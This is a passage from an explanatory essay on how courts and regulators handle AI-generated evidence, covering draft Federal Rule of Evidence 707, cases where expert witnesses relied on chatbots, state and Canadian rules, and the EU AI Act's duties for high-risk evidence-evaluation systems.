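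Rule 707 is still a draft, whatever the members concluded in Boston. If the Standing Committee approved a new version for publication in summer 2027, the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, on the timetable Judge Furman described for Rule 901(c). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) made a similar estimate in May and noted that the delay may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. The delay can show this only if judges and lawyers record the cases in which AI output reaches a jury without an expert.

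### Experts who rely on AI

Courts can already deal with experts who use AI, and some judges have done so firmly. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York, a damages expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. He could not remember what he had asked it or say what sources it had used.

Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot a simple question about the value of an investment on three court computers and got three answers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but a calculator would have given the same answer every time. In PCAST's terms, the method was not repeatable. The judge held that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by AI, and that a court should hold a Frye hearing before admitting it.

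In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. Minnesota had hired him to help defend a law against election deepfakes. He had used a chatbot while drafting, and the declaration cited two articles that do not exist. A lawyer can find this kind of error by looking up the article, but a wrong match score is much harder to spot because it looks the same as a correct score.

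In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* described an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit whose use of ChatGPT to help create his report hurt him at trial. All three experts had to answer for their use of AI because they were witnesses. If a party had offered only a chatbot's answer, nobody could have questioned the chatbot.

Federal judges can also consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a nonbinding guide to assessing experts from the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies. The fourth edition came out at the end of 2025 with a new chapter on artificial intelligence. The third edition dates from 2011, and if the fifth takes as long, most of the programs that judges have to assess will be newer than the manual.

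### Rules in the states, Canada and the European Union

Most American prosecutions take place in state courts, which often copy the federal rules. Colorado's evidence committee put the federal proposal for Rule 707 on its December 2025 agenda (Colorado Supreme Court, 2025). If federal judges abandon the draft, states will have to write their own rules, and Bellin reports that they have been unable to agree on a solution.

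A Louisiana act of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who offers evidence that he knew or should have known was false or artificially manipulated must disclose the fact. Lawyers are well placed to check evidence because they usually see it long before the judge does. But the act amends the state's code of civil procedure, not its criminal rules, and it concerns authenticity rather than reliability, so a genuine printout from a worthless program would pass.

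According to Lee, the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines of October 2026 explain how judges should apply existing principles, including authentication, reliability, chain of custody, and cross-examination. They add no new law. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has gone further and is drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes for civil cases. Wilbur reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) that the text was expected in November. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than a rule, but a defendant can't insist that a judge follow it.

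The European Union regulates the programs themselves. Its AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if police or prosecutors use them to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. Developers of such systems must use suitable and representative data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties overlap heavily with the questions in the Rule 707 note, but they apply before anyone uses the program in a case, and whether or not a defense lawyer objects. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027.

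The act does not tell courts when to exclude evidence, which remains mainly a matter for each country's law. It goes further than Rule 707 on facial recognition searches of recorded images, because police may not take a decision that harms someone legally, such as an arrest, based solely on the program's output. This restriction would cover arrests like those of Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps in the United States, though a second weak piece of evidence, such as a witness's choice from a line-up, might satisfy it.
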